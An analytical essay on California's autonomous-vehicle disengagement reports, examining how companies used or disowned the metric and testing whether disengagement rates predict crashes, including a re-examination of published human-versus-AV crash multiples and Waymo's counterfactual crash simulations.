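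Waymo (2019) wrote that a lower disengagement rate "shows that our cars are getting better". It also wrote that disengagements would occur as it moved into new areas and added new skills, and that these were a good thing because they revealed problems to solve. Each statement is reasonable, but by using both, Waymo could have presented almost any result as good news, unless it had said beforehand which changes in testing it expected to raise the rate.

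Industry totals are even harder to interpret because companies join and leave. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that reported disengagements had declined while distances grew. It described this as a possible sign of better technology, but warned that operating conditions and reporting practices differed too much for direct comparison. One company can also dominate the total. Apple filed about 73% of disengagements for 2022 and 49% for 2023. The total fell from 8,216 to 6,562, but without Apple it rose by about half, from roughly 2,240 to 3,370. The decline in the industry total therefore came from Apple. The increase among the other companies doesn't show that their cars got worse, because these figures are counts, not rates.

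### Who gains from a low number

A company can use a low disengagement rate to attract investors, partners and passengers, and it can lower the rate without improving its cars. Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* quotes an interview in which Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars, said he would do "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and the real testing elsewhere. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida had become centres for testing partly because they didn't require companies to disclose disengagements.

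Delaying a takeover is the more dangerous way to lower a disengagement rate. Urmson told the same outlet that measuring a company by its rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel the pressure just when they must decide whether to act. He was describing a risk, not a known incident. The evidence that companies choose favourable definitions is much better than the evidence that they encourage drivers to wait. But the reports wouldn't reveal a late takeover that ended well, so the lack of documented cases isn't very reassuring.

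Companies can also choose which period to advertise. In a report quoted by Consumer Watchdog, a company with seven licensed cars told the DMV that it had improved from 3 miles per disengagement in August 2016 to 110 in November 2017. Its totals for the whole reporting period, 6,572 miles and 151 disengagements, give an average of 44 miles per disengagement.

Critics of the industry have the opposite interest, because high counts support their case. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* compared Waymo's 2016 count with Delphi's 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles and called all of them failures. The comparison did not account for the different roads or the drivers' precautionary takeovers. The group used the numbers to argue that no company's cars were ready to drive without a person at the wheel.

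### The companies' case against the measure

Early in 2020, three leading developers publicly rejected disengagement rates within a few weeks of one another. Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief technology officer of Cruise, wrote in January that the DMV's report was "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". He called it a myth that disengagements show whether a vehicle is ready for commercial service. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt argued that drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or reacted to something that the car could have handled. He compared this to sitting in the back of a car and feeling the urge to grab the wheel. He also accused companies of designing demonstration rides to limit disengagements by avoiding cyclists, pedestrians and difficult manoeuvres.

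Urmson objected that the industry had no clear definition of a disengagement and that companies kept moving to harder driving. Urmson wrote in February that "using these statistics as a measuring stick is misguided". Waymo said on Twitter the same month that the metric "does not provide relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver".

All three companies had an interest in how the metric was judged. Aurora's disengagement rate was about 140 times Waymo's, and Urmson was promoting a strategy of testing mostly in simulation, which the reports didn't include. A year earlier, Waymo had published its own improvement, as its figure for 2018 nearly doubled to 11,017 miles per disengagement. It said then that it also looked at other data, but it treated the lower rate as evidence of better driving. By the time Waymo dismissed the metric, its figure was 8% higher than Cruise's, down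 from about double.

Cruise is a less obvious case of a company disowning a bad result, because its miles per disengagement had risen by 134% in 2019. But Cruise used the measure again when convenient. The Robot Report noted that in February 2021, a year after Vogt's post, Cruise advertised its average for 2020 and an even better figure for the second half of that year, more than 60,000 miles per disengagement.

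Although the companies have a stake in the matter, the evidence supports most of what they wrote. Seegert and colleagues found unnecessary takeovers when they examined the recordings, and the DMV agreed that the reports weren't suitable for ranking companies. But these arguments also apply to Waymo's claims in 2019 and Cruise's in 2021. A company shouldn't advertise improvements in its own rate if it considers the rate meaningless when a rival is ahead.

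The companies were also partly responsible for the lack of detail in the reports. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of their objections were valid but that others came across as "disingenuous", because companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. The rule already required them to describe the causes in detail. Later reports support his criticism. Khan and colleagues found only 542 different descriptions among the 14,778 disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023, so most entries repeated a stock phrase. Earlier reports were even less detailed. Boggs and colleagues had to discard about 147,000 of 159,840 disengagements because the two companies that reported them explained every driver takeover with the words "operator takeover".

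The critics offered alternatives that the public could not check in early 2020. Urmson proposed judging a company by how fast its engineering advanced, including whether new software passed virtual tests based on past mistakes. Vogt promised a statistically sound comparison of automated and human driving once Cruise's cars were ready for service. The DMV's reports were at least available for every company with a permit.

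### What one company's reports can show

Researchers learned more from the reports by asking why cars disengaged than by comparing how often each company's cars did. In *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) used the reports from 2014 to 2017 to analyse how often disengagements occurred, how far cars drove on average before one, and what triggered them. They described the data as fragmented and identified several shortcomings in the rules.

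Favarò and colleagues called disengagements "safety-critical failures", which seems to contradict Vogt's account of courtesy and overcaution. Much of the disagreement is about what makes a disengagement matter. For Vogt, it mattered only if the car would otherwise have done something wrong. Favarò and colleagues were also concerned with the handover, because the driver must regain control safely and in time whatever the reason for it. In their view, an unnecessary takeover is weak evidence about the software, but it still risks a bad handover.

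Like Banerjee and colleagues, they found that total disengagements rose with total miles. That result is almost guaranteed, since neither running total can go down. The slope is more useful because it shows how often a company's cars disengage per mile. If it flattens as the miles accumulate, the cars are disengaging less often, and the checks above can help explain why.

The causes of a company's disengagements can show where its problems were concentrated. In Banerjee and colleagues' analysis, 83% of Volkswagen's disengagements came from hardware or software faults such as system crashes and timer errors. At Delphi, only 12% did, while half came from failures to perceive the surroundings correctly and most of the rest from poor planning or control. Apparently, Volkswagen needed a more dependable computer system and Delphi needed better perception. Comparing causes is safer than comparing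 rates because it doesn't depend on how many miles each company drove or how difficult those miles were, but it still depends on which disengagements each company chose to report.

A reader can also follow recurring causes from year to year. Khan and colleagues attributed 30% of the 2022 disengagements of aiMotive, a developer of automated-driving software, to localization, meaning that the car misjudged its position or had a faulty map. They attributed none of the 2023 disengagements to it. The company may have solved the problem, changed its routes, or changed the wording of its reports. Calculating a separate rate for each cause, instead of comparing percentages, can help narrow this down. If a company fixes half its localization faults and nothing else changes, the percentage for every other cause goes up, even though none of those other faults has become more common.

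Percentages from different studies should be compared only if their categories match. The DMV never provided a list of causes, so each group of researchers made its own. Banerjee and colleagues counted bad weather and undetected construction zones as perception problems, and attributed about 44% of disengagements to perception. Boggs and colleagues put weather, construction and other road users in a separate category, and attributed 21% to perception. The two groups also used different years and companies, but part of the gap comes from the difference in categories.

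Even a single entry can be evidence of a fault. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019), Templeton identified a few Waymo disengagements in which the car's perception system had failed to detect something. A low overall rate doesn't make such a failure harmless. An outsider can reasonably ask the company what the system missed, whether the car would have hit it, and what the engineers changed afterwards.

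### Miles per intervention in customers' cars

Carmakers and volunteers also publish figures for cars that customers drive, usually as miles or kilometres per intervention. Most of these cars have driver-assistance systems, which California's reports excluded. The same checks apply, but these figures are generally harder to compare because no regulator has defined what counts as an intervention and the drivers aren't employees following instructions.

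The best evidence on why customers intervene comes from *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), which is based on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta systems. It sorts their reasons for disengaging into 35 types. Only seven are situations the system couldn't handle. Five concern the driver's own state, 17 the driver's perception of the automation, three the driver's perception of other people, and three the system's perception of the driver. These counts of types don't show how often each reason occurred, but they suggest that a raw count of interventions would mix failures of the car with interventions that reflect the driver's state and perceptions.

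Before comparing figures from a crowdsourced Tesla tracker, a reader needs to know whether contributors log every intervention or only those they consider critical. Apple's two figures show how much that choice can matter. Customers also decide when to switch the system on. If they use it mainly on roads where they trust it, the average will be better than over all their driving. They have no common instructions, so a nervous owner and a relaxed one can produce very different figures with the same software.

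Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. New contributors may join when a new software version is released, or the update may lead existing ones to try harder streets. The volunteers may also be unusual. Of those interviewed in the 2024 study, 91% were men and 30% worked as engineers. A tracker would give a better comparison if it followed the same drivers on the same routes before and after an update and used the same definition of an intervention throughout.

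A carmaker has more complete data than volunteers do, but it also has a product to sell. A carmaker in China or elsewhere that advertises a long distance per intervention should publish at least the number of interventions, the total distance, the roads included and the rule for excluding events. Without these, an outsider can't calculate a margin of error for the figure or compare it with a rival's.

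## Testing whether disengagements predict crashes

A disengagement rate works as a proxy for safety only if it rises and falls with the crash rate, which careful counting and testing on the same streets every year do not guarantee. California's records seem ideal for checking this because companies also had to report every crash that injured someone or damaged property within ten business days. Few researchers have tested the link directly, but a simple test on Google's figures gives evidence against it.

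### Crashes and miles driven

Dixit and colleagues analysed both sets of reports for September 2014 to November 2015. They found strong correlations between crashes and miles driven, but did not compare crashes with disengagements.

Using each company's monthly figures, Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between miles and crashes. Much of this probably reflects the gap between Google and everyone else. Google drove 92% of the miles and had nine of the ten crashes, while the other companies had few miles and no crashes in almost every month. For Google alone, the correlation was 0.49. Dixit and colleagues called this statistically significant, although its p-value of 0.065 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With only fifteen months of data, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.80, so the true correlation could be almost anything from zero to strong.

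Their highest correlation, 0.98, was between cumulative miles and cumulative crashes. Running totals can only go up, so two of them will nearly always correlate strongly. This is true even if the monthly figures move in exactly opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| Month | Miles (thousands) | Crashes | Total miles so far (thousands) | Total crashes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
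| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 21 | 21 |

Monthly miles and monthly crashes have a perfect negative correlation (−1), but their running totals have a correlation of +0.91.

Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, repeated the cumulative calculation with a longer run of data and got 0.986. They conceded that the result "may seem evident". They had hoped to see the curve flatten as the cars learned from their mistakes, but it had not.

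Banerjee and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between what they describe as crashes per mile and miles driven. They suggest that manufacturers were finding the problems behind crashes and fixing them quickly. But a positive correlation would mean that the crash rate rose as companies drove more. They more likely correlated cumulative crashes with cumulative miles, in which case the figure isn't evidence about whether manufacturers fixed the problems.

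Dixit and colleagues concluded more modestly that miles are a reasonable measure of exposure to crashes. That justifies calculating crashes per mile, but ten crashes are too few to support much more. Google's nine crashes in 424,332 miles give a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 miles, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 4.0. It is also uncertain whether the car in the tenth crash, Delphi's, was driving itself. Dixit and colleagues list it as driving itself, but Favarò and colleagues list it as driven by a person.

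### Google's rate fell fourfold and its crashes did not

Banerjee and colleagues compiled totals that allow a direct test. Only Google, later Waymo, had enough crashes in both of the first two reporting periods.

| Google/Waymo | Sept 2014 – Nov 2015 | Dec 2015 – Nov 2016 | Second period ÷ first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles | 424,332 | 635,868 | | |
| Disengagements | 341 | 123 | | |
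| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Crashes | 9 | 16 | | |
| Crashes per 100,000 miles | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.52 to 2.7 |

The interval for the crash ratio uses the same formula as the interval for Nuro's two rates. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/9 + 1/16), or 0.417, so the interval runs from 1.19 ÷ 2.26 to 1.19 × 2.26.

If the crash rate had fallen in proportion to the disengagement rate, the crash ratio would also have been about 0.24, and Google would have had about three crashes in the second period. That ratio is well outside the interval. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost half in the crash rate to more than a doubling.

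The count of 16 is probably too high. Favarò and colleagues give the date of every crash, and only 12 of Google's fall between December 2015 and November 2016. Banerjee and colleagues seem to have included some later crashes, an easy mistake because the DMV published crash reports throughout the year but mileage only once a year. With 12 crashes, the ratio is 0.89, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.1. In two of the 12, a person was driving with the automated mode off. Without those two, the ratio is 0.74, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.8, which still narrowly excludes 0.24.

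Google had one crash for every 38 disengagements in the first period and one for every 10 in the second, using the count of 12 crashes, so the first ratio could not have predicted the second period's crashes from its disengagements. The ratio is just as unstable across the industry. Banerjee and colleagues found one crash for every 127 disengagements. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, worked with 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or one crash for every 1,289 disengagements. Without the roughly 147,000 disengagements that they discarded for lack of detail, the ratio is about one in 100.

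Banerjee and colleagues' table gives both crashes and miles for three other companies. The disengagement rate fell and the crash rate rose at Nissan and Cruise, while the reverse happened at Delphi. Nissan and Delphi had one crash each, which is too few to show that disengagements prevent crashes. But nothing in these early reports shows the two rates rising or falling together within a company.

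The longer record also doesn't show crashes becoming less frequent as disengagements did. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* covers 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car was driving itself at the time or until shortly before. There were 95 in about 3.43 million miles from 2015 to 2018 and 73 in 2.58 million miles in 2019, or about 28 per million miles in both periods. Between 2016 and 2019, Waymo went from about 5,170 to 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise from 65 to 12,221. These two companies drove over 90% of the miles in the crash study. Each company's cars could still have improved, because a larger share of driving on difficult streets would push the overall crash rate up.

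### Differences between companies

Comparing companies with one another gives the proxy more support. Cruise disengaged about 79 times as often per mile as Waymo in the 2016 reports, and it also crashed more often. Banerjee and colleagues' count of 14 Cruise crashes in 9,730 miles exaggerates the difference, since Favarò and colleagues list only one Cruise crash in that reporting year. But the five-year figures have enough crashes to be convincing:

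| 2015–2019 | Autonomous miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,122,878 | 63 | 15 |
| Cruise | 1,420,360 | 95 | 67 |

Cruise's crash rate was 4.4 times Waymo's (95% interval 3.2 to 6.0). Anyone who had predicted from the early disengagement reports alone that Cruise would crash more often would have been correct.

This could be because Cruise had the weaker driving system, or because it tested in San Francisco while Waymo also drove in quieter suburbs. Crowded streets probably raise both disengagement and crash rates. If the streets explain the difference, the disengagement rate would help predict where crashes happen without showing whose system was better.

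The size of a gap in disengagements is also a poor guide to the gap in crashes. A 79-fold difference in disengagements went with a roughly fourfold difference in crashes. Apple is a more extreme case. In 2019 it reported a disengagement about every 118 miles, over a hundred times Waymo's rate. If crashes were proportional to disengagements, Waymo's 15 crashes per million miles would imply about 150 crashes for Apple in the 88,283 miles its cars drove over the five years. Its cars actually crashed once, and although Apple drove too little to have a well-measured crash rate, that is far below 150. Most of the difference presumably comes from what Apple counted as a disengagement and how cautious its drivers were.

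### The claim that automated vehicles were 15 to 4,000 times worse

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that human drivers were 15 to 4,000 times less likely than automated vehicles to crash over the same distance. Later papers repeated the claim, including *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* in its literature review. The calculation includes disengagements, which could give the impression that the study had linked them to crashes.

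Some of the crash reports had the vehicle's identity blacked out, so Banerjee and colleagues couldn't work out crashes per mile for each car. They divided disengagements per mile by disengagements per crash:

(disengagements / miles) ÷ (disengagements / crashes) = crashes / miles

The disengagements cancel out of the formula. If a company's disengagement count doubled and nothing else changed, both terms on the left would double and the result would stay the same. The formula reduces to crashes divided by miles, so it can't provide evidence that disengagements predict crashes.

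It also introduced an error, because Banerjee and colleagues used the median rate among a company's cars for the first term but the company's totals for the second, so the disengagements no longer cancel. For Cruise, the median was 0.177 disengagements per mile, while the total count divided by the total miles is 0.028. This mismatch alone made Cruise's crash rate look more than six times as high as it was.

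| Company | Crashes | Miles | Published multiple of the human rate | Multiple from crashes ÷ miles | Multiple using only crashes up to November 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 25 | 1,060,200 | 21 | 12 | 10 (21 crashes) |
| Delphi | 1 | 19,751 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Nissan | 1 | 5,584 | 15 | 90 | 90 |
| Cruise | 14 | 10,015 | 4,421 | 699 | 50 (1 crash) |

The "15" in the headline appears to be a decimal-point error, since Nissan's published crash rate of 0.0003057 per mile is 153 times the human rate of 0.000002. According to Favarò and colleagues, a person was driving the Nissan when it crashed, so it shouldn't have been in the comparison. The "4,000" is Cruise's figure, which falls to about 50 after correcting the formula and the dates. Because that figure is based on one crash, the true multiple could easily be 1 or 250.

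The remaining figure, Waymo's multiple of about 10, depends on the human benchmark of one crash per 500,000 miles. Favarò and colleagues show that this benchmark comes from dividing the 6.3 million crashes in the United States in 2015 by 3.15 trillion miles. The Waymo and human figures were based on counts of different things.

Automated-vehicle companies had to report even very minor collisions. In two of Google's reported crashes, neither vehicle was damaged. In another, the only damage was that the other car's side mirror had folded in slightly. National crash totals leave out most collisions like these, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes are missing. Banerjee and colleagues say in a footnote that crash reporting was unequal, but they attribute this to the human-driver data covering only highways and freeways.

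The two rates also count a collision between two cars differently. It adds only one crash to the national total, though both cars were in it. An automated vehicle's rate includes every crash it was in, so the fair comparison is with how often an ordinary car is in a crash. This is probably why *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* gives a much higher figure for passenger cars, 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2018.

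On that benchmark, Waymo's 21 crashes in 1.06 million miles are about 4.5 times the human rate. If 60% of human crashes are missing, the multiple drops to a little under 2. These estimates are rough, but both are well below the range of 15 to 4,000. Even so, a fleet with a trained person ready to take over should do better than ordinary drivers.

### Studies that link the two sets of reports

Researchers have to match individual disengagement and crash reports to tell whether a particular disengagement came just before a particular crash, because annual totals can't show this. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes*, matched reports by date, manufacturer and type of vehicle for 180 crashes in San Francisco. In 84 of these crashes, a person had been driving for some time beforehand. Of the other 96, about 35%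 involved a disengagement before impact.

Crash rates calculated from these files need the same separation, because including all 180 crashes would almost double the rate for automated driving. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that only 54% of reported crashes up to March 2020 happened in autonomous mode. But leaving out every crash in which a person had control at impact would also be wrong, because a driver may take over half a second before a collision that the system caused. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an analysis by the US road-safety regulator, therefore includes any crash in which the driving system was on at some point in the previous 30 seconds.

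Ren and colleagues also found a few disengagements in the crash reports that were missing from the disengagement reports. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* describes the same problem. The published rates therefore left out some of the disengagements most clearly connected to a crash.

#### What happened just before the crash

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* breaks each of its 168 crashes into a chain of events, such as "the automated vehicle slows down, the driver disengages, another vehicle hits it". A disengagement appears in 41 of the chains, or 24%. In 68% of those 41 chains, the collision was the next event after the disengagement.

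The 68% means that when a driver took over and a crash followed anyway, there was usually no time for another manoeuvre in between. It is not the chance that a disengagement leads to an immediate crash, because the sample contains only crashes and so excludes disengagements that ended safely. The chance that any given disengagement ends in a crash is far lower. Banerjee and colleagues put it at 0.8%, and even that is too high, because they divided all 42 crashes by all 5,328 disengagements, and most of those crashes probably involved no disengagement. In Favarò and colleagues' list, which covers much of the same period, the driver had disengaged beforehand in only 6 of 26 crashes.

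Of the 41 disengagements before crashes, 19 were precautions by the test driver and 16 were reactions to a reckless road user. Three followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned and one was a driver's error. None had a perception, hardware or software fault as its recorded cause. Similarly, Favarò and colleagues found no crash in which the system had disengaged itself.

Yet such faults account for a large share of reported disengagements. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Boggs and colleagues attributed 89% of disengagements to the driving system, including 26% to hardware and software and 21% to perception. If these faults rarely come just before a crash, a company could fix hundreds of them and greatly improve its disengagement rate with little effect on its crashes. The comparison isn't exact, because different researchers classified the causes, and a "precaution"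 may have been a response to something the software was about to get wrong. The faults may also be dangerous but rarely precede crashes because drivers handle them well.

#### Statistical models of disengagements and crashes

Boggs and colleagues had data on both crashes and disengagements, but they mainly studied who initiates a disengagement and why. In their model, as summarised by Sinha and colleagues, the probability that the system initiated a disengagement rose by 0.014 with each additional month of testing. These results help explain what the disengagement counts contain, but the model's outcome was the initiator, so it doesn't test whether disengagements predict crashes.

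Khattak, Fontaine and Smith (2021), in *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic*, came closer to testing whether disengagements predict crashes. They sorted events into disengagements with a crash, disengagements without a crash, and crashes without a disengagement. They then fitted a nested logit model, which estimates how each recorded circumstance changes the probability of each outcome while allowing some outcomes to be more alike than others. They also fitted endogenous switching models, which use separate equations for events with and without a disengagement. These models are meant to correct for factors missing from the records, such as a chaotic junction, that may make both a disengagement and a crash more likely.

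Software failures and the actions of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. Cars also disengaged less often as the technology matured, by an estimated 8%. Khattak, Fontaine and Smith concluded that disengagements are part of how these vehicles stay safe, and that some alerts were needed to avoid certain failures with the technology of the time.

That is a reasonable view of what a takeover is for. As a test of the proxy, though, the three outcomes leave out the most common one, a mile in which nothing happens. Every event in such a data set that isn't a disengagement has to be a crash, because otherwise it wouldn't be there. Crashes therefore make up 100% of the events without a disengagement and a tiny share of the events with one. Disengaging would look protective in these data even if it had no effect on safety. The models can compare one kind of event with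 another, but they can't show whether a company with more disengagements per mile will have more crashes per mile. (Sinha and colleagues describe the model as including "no disengagement" as an outcome, which makes it sound as if ordinary driving was in it.)

*Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* (Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha, 2025) cites a more favourable result, a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues that found an association between disengagements and crash risk in the California data. It also cites a study by Sinha's group, which concluded that a falling number of disengagements doesn't necessarily mean better technology. The two findings can both be true. Companies that drive more have more disengagements and more crashes, and harder streets probably raise both rates, so we should expect some association. That association would support using disengagement rates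 to track progress only if it held per mile and within one company over time, which it did not in Google's first two reports.

### Takeovers remove the crashes they would predict

Suppose a test car is about to pull out in front of a lorry and the driver brakes in time. This adds a disengagement to the record but no crash. The takeover is strong evidence that the car was dangerous, but it also prevented the crash it would have predicted. Crash counts are therefore a weaker measure of the driving system's safety when test drivers are better at preventing crashes.

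A small model makes the consequences clearer. For every 100,000 miles, let

- h be the number of situations that would end in a crash if the driver did nothing
- c be the share of those situations in which the driver takes over in time
- u be the number of takeovers that weren't needed to prevent a crash
- b be the number of crashes that no takeover could have prevented, such as being hit from behind at a red light.

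Then

disengagements = c × h + u

crashes = (1 − c) × h + b

The numbers below are invented, but they are of roughly the same size as Google's early rates.

| Per 100,000 miles | h | c | u | b | Disengagements | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 95% | 70 | 2 | 79.5 | 2.5 |
| Drivers become more alert | 10 | 99% | 70 | 2 | 79.9 | 2.1 |
| Software becomes twice as safe | 5 | 95% | 70 | 2 | 74.8 | 2.3 |
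| Software becomes twice as safe, drivers relax | 5 | 80% | 70 | 2 | 74.0 | 3.0 |
| Drivers make fewer unneeded takeovers | 10 | 95% | 10 | 2 | 19.5 | 2.5 |

When drivers become more alert, disengagements rise and crashes fall. When the software improves, both fall, but too slightly to notice in a year's data. When the software improves and drivers relax because of it, disengagements fall and crashes rise. When drivers stop making unneeded takeovers, the disengagement rate falls fourfold and crashes don't change. Google's results were close to this last pattern, but that doesn't prove that fewer unneeded takeovers were the cause. Google's software may have improved a great deal, reducing the number of times drivers had to prevent a crash but not the number of crashes.

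So a weak correlation between disengagements and crashes doesn't prove that disengagements are unrelated to danger. It can't be used to defend the proxy either, since the same reasoning would excuse any result. To test the proxy, researchers can find out which takeovers prevented a crash, for example by simulating what the car would have done, or look at crashes in driverless operation, where no test driver can prevent them. In the starting row of the table, removing the driver would raise the crash rate from 2.5 to 12 per 100,000 miles. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* similarly warns that its own crash rates don't reflect the true safety of the driving systems because people were still intervening.

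### Crashes that no takeover would have prevented

In the model, b stands for the crashes beyond the test driver's control. These seem to be the majority in the California data. In seven of the ten crashes that Dixit and colleagues used, another vehicle ran into the stopped automated vehicle. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, 92% of the crashes ended with another road user hitting the automated vehicle, and in 40% the automated vehicle had stopped first.

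Test drivers had little chance of avoiding many of the rear-end collisions. Favarò and colleagues found that in 62% of them, neither the driver nor the driving system detected the approaching vehicle in time, so there was no disengagement. Disengagement counts therefore omit these crashes and similar near misses.

There are very few crashes in which the automated vehicle was at fault, so it is difficult to test the proxy against those alone. Of the 26 crashes in Favarò and colleagues' list, the automated vehicle was at fault in four, and a person was driving in two of those. Google had only one at-fault crash in automated mode across both reporting periods, a collision with a bus in February 2016. In Sinha and colleagues' larger data set, the automated vehicle was at fault in 12% of crashes, or about 30 across the whole industry in more than five years, and a person was driving in some of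 those.

Legal fault is also too narrow a test, because a car can contribute to a crash without being at fault. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo car that signalled a right turn, stopped, and then crept forward so its sensors could detect cross traffic. The driver behind thought the car was going ahead, moved forward and hit it. That driver was legally at fault, but a car that behaved more predictably might have avoided the collision.

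Favarò and colleagues interpret the pattern differently. Rear-end collisions made up 62% of the crashes in their list, compared with about 30% for conventional vehicles, and they suggest that automated vehicles were effectively preventing other types of crash. Their own rates don't support this, because the list includes about ten crashes of other types in about 1.09 million miles, over six times the rate of such crashes in their human benchmark. Unequal reporting may explain the whole difference, but a high share of rear-end crashes isn't evidence that the cars were good at avoiding other types.

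Sometimes the takeover itself plays a part in the crash. Banerjee and colleagues describe another case, in which a Waymo car decided to yield to a pedestrian but didn't stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes behind rear-ended the car. In 16 of the 168 chains in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, the automated vehicle slowed, a disengagement followed, and then another road user hit the vehicle. We can't tell from the reports whether these crashes would have happened without the takeover. If some would not have, disengagements and crashes could be linked for a reason unrelated to how well the car drives itself.

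### What a better test would need

A convincing test would follow each company over several years and check whether changes in its disengagement rate go with changes in its crashes per mile in the same year or the next. It would count only crashes in which the automated system was on shortly before impact. It would also look separately at crashes in which the automated vehicle was moving, because a car waiting at a red light can be hit however good its software is.

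The test would need far more driving than Google did in 2015 and 2016. Suppose a company's disengagement rate halves, and the question is whether its crash rate also halved or stayed the same. An 80% chance of telling these apart at the usual 95% confidence level would require about 49 crashes in the first period and 24 in the second. At 2 crashes per 100,000 miles, that is about 2.5 million miles in each period. Waymo drove 3.3 million test miles in California in the 2025 reporting year, so the largest fleets may drive enough for the test. If the crash rate has fallen since 2016, the test would need proportionally more miles.

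Even if disengagements were found to predict crashes, the finding would mostly concern minor ones. Banerjee and colleagues found that the two vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 mph in more than 80% of the collisions, and *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* found injuries in 12% of its crashes. A measure that predicted minor crashes wouldn't necessarily predict deaths. California ended the reporting requirement in April 2026, so any test there will have to use the old records.

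## Estimating which takeovers prevented a crash

Crash counts leave out the crashes that test drivers prevented, so companies estimate those with counterfactual simulation, which replays a disengagement on a computer to work out what would probably have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rates the credibility of this approach as very high, because the software drove the car for the vast majority of the time and the simulation covers only the seconds after each takeover.

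### Replaying a takeover without the driver

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does it:

1. Take the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with its sensor recordings.
2. Leave out the driver's steering and braking, and let the driving software continue from that point. Waymo used the software version that was in the car at the time. Later versions had learned from the same takeovers, so they would have made the results look too good.
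3. Compare the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If they never overlap, there was no contact.
4. If they do overlap, replace the other road user's recorded path with a modelled reaction, and check again.
5. If there is still contact, estimate its severity from what the car hit or what hit it, the impact speed and the angle.

The fourth step is needed because other people would have reacted to what the car did. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the software keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind hits the car because that vehicle's driver had no reason to brake in the recording. A real driver would probably have braked when the car kept slowing. Waymo's model therefore gives that driver a response time and a limited ability to brake or swerve,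 based on data from human collisions and near-collisions.

Waymo applies these models only when it finds an overlap, so they can remove a contact but can't add one. Suppose a test driver sounds the horn while taking over, and a cyclist swerves clear. The replay would keep the swerve but not the horn that prompted it, so it could miss a collision.

### From replays to a crash rate

To turn replays into a crash rate, sort the disengagements into types, such as automatic and manual. Then

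crash rate without a driver = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + a

For each type, r is the number of disengagements per mile and p is the probability of contact if the driver had not taken over. The last term, a, is the rate of crashes with no takeover beforehand. The formula assumes those crashes would have happened anyway.

### Google's 13 simulated contacts

Google's first report, for 2014–15, lists 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the system detected a failure, and the other 69 were takeovers that Google judged necessary for safe operation. According to Dixit and colleagues, Google's simulations showed that 13 of the 69 would have ended in a collision without the takeover. That is about one per 33,000 miles, with a 95% Poisson interval from one per 19,000 to one per 61,000 miles.

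"Collision" is too strong a word for some of these events, which Urmson called simulated contacts. Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) quotes him as writing that two involved traffic cones and that another driver's reckless behaviour caused three. Without the two cone contacts, the rate is one per 39,000 miles. The three blamed on other drivers should stay in the count even if Google assigned fault correctly, because a car without a test driver would meet the same reckless drivers.

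Dixit and colleagues still describe the other 56 takeovers as safety-critical, for reasons such as the car misreading traffic lights or failing to yield to pedestrians. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction hits nothing in a replay, but it could hit something if it did the same at a busy one.

Google also left out many takeovers. Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016), which covers the following year, says that its cars switched out of automated mode many thousands of times a year and that the company considered most of these events routine. Engineers used the simulator to help decide which of the drivers' takeovers mattered for safety. If a simulation wrongly indicated that a takeover didn't matter for safety, the event could be missing from both the disengagements and the simulated contacts.

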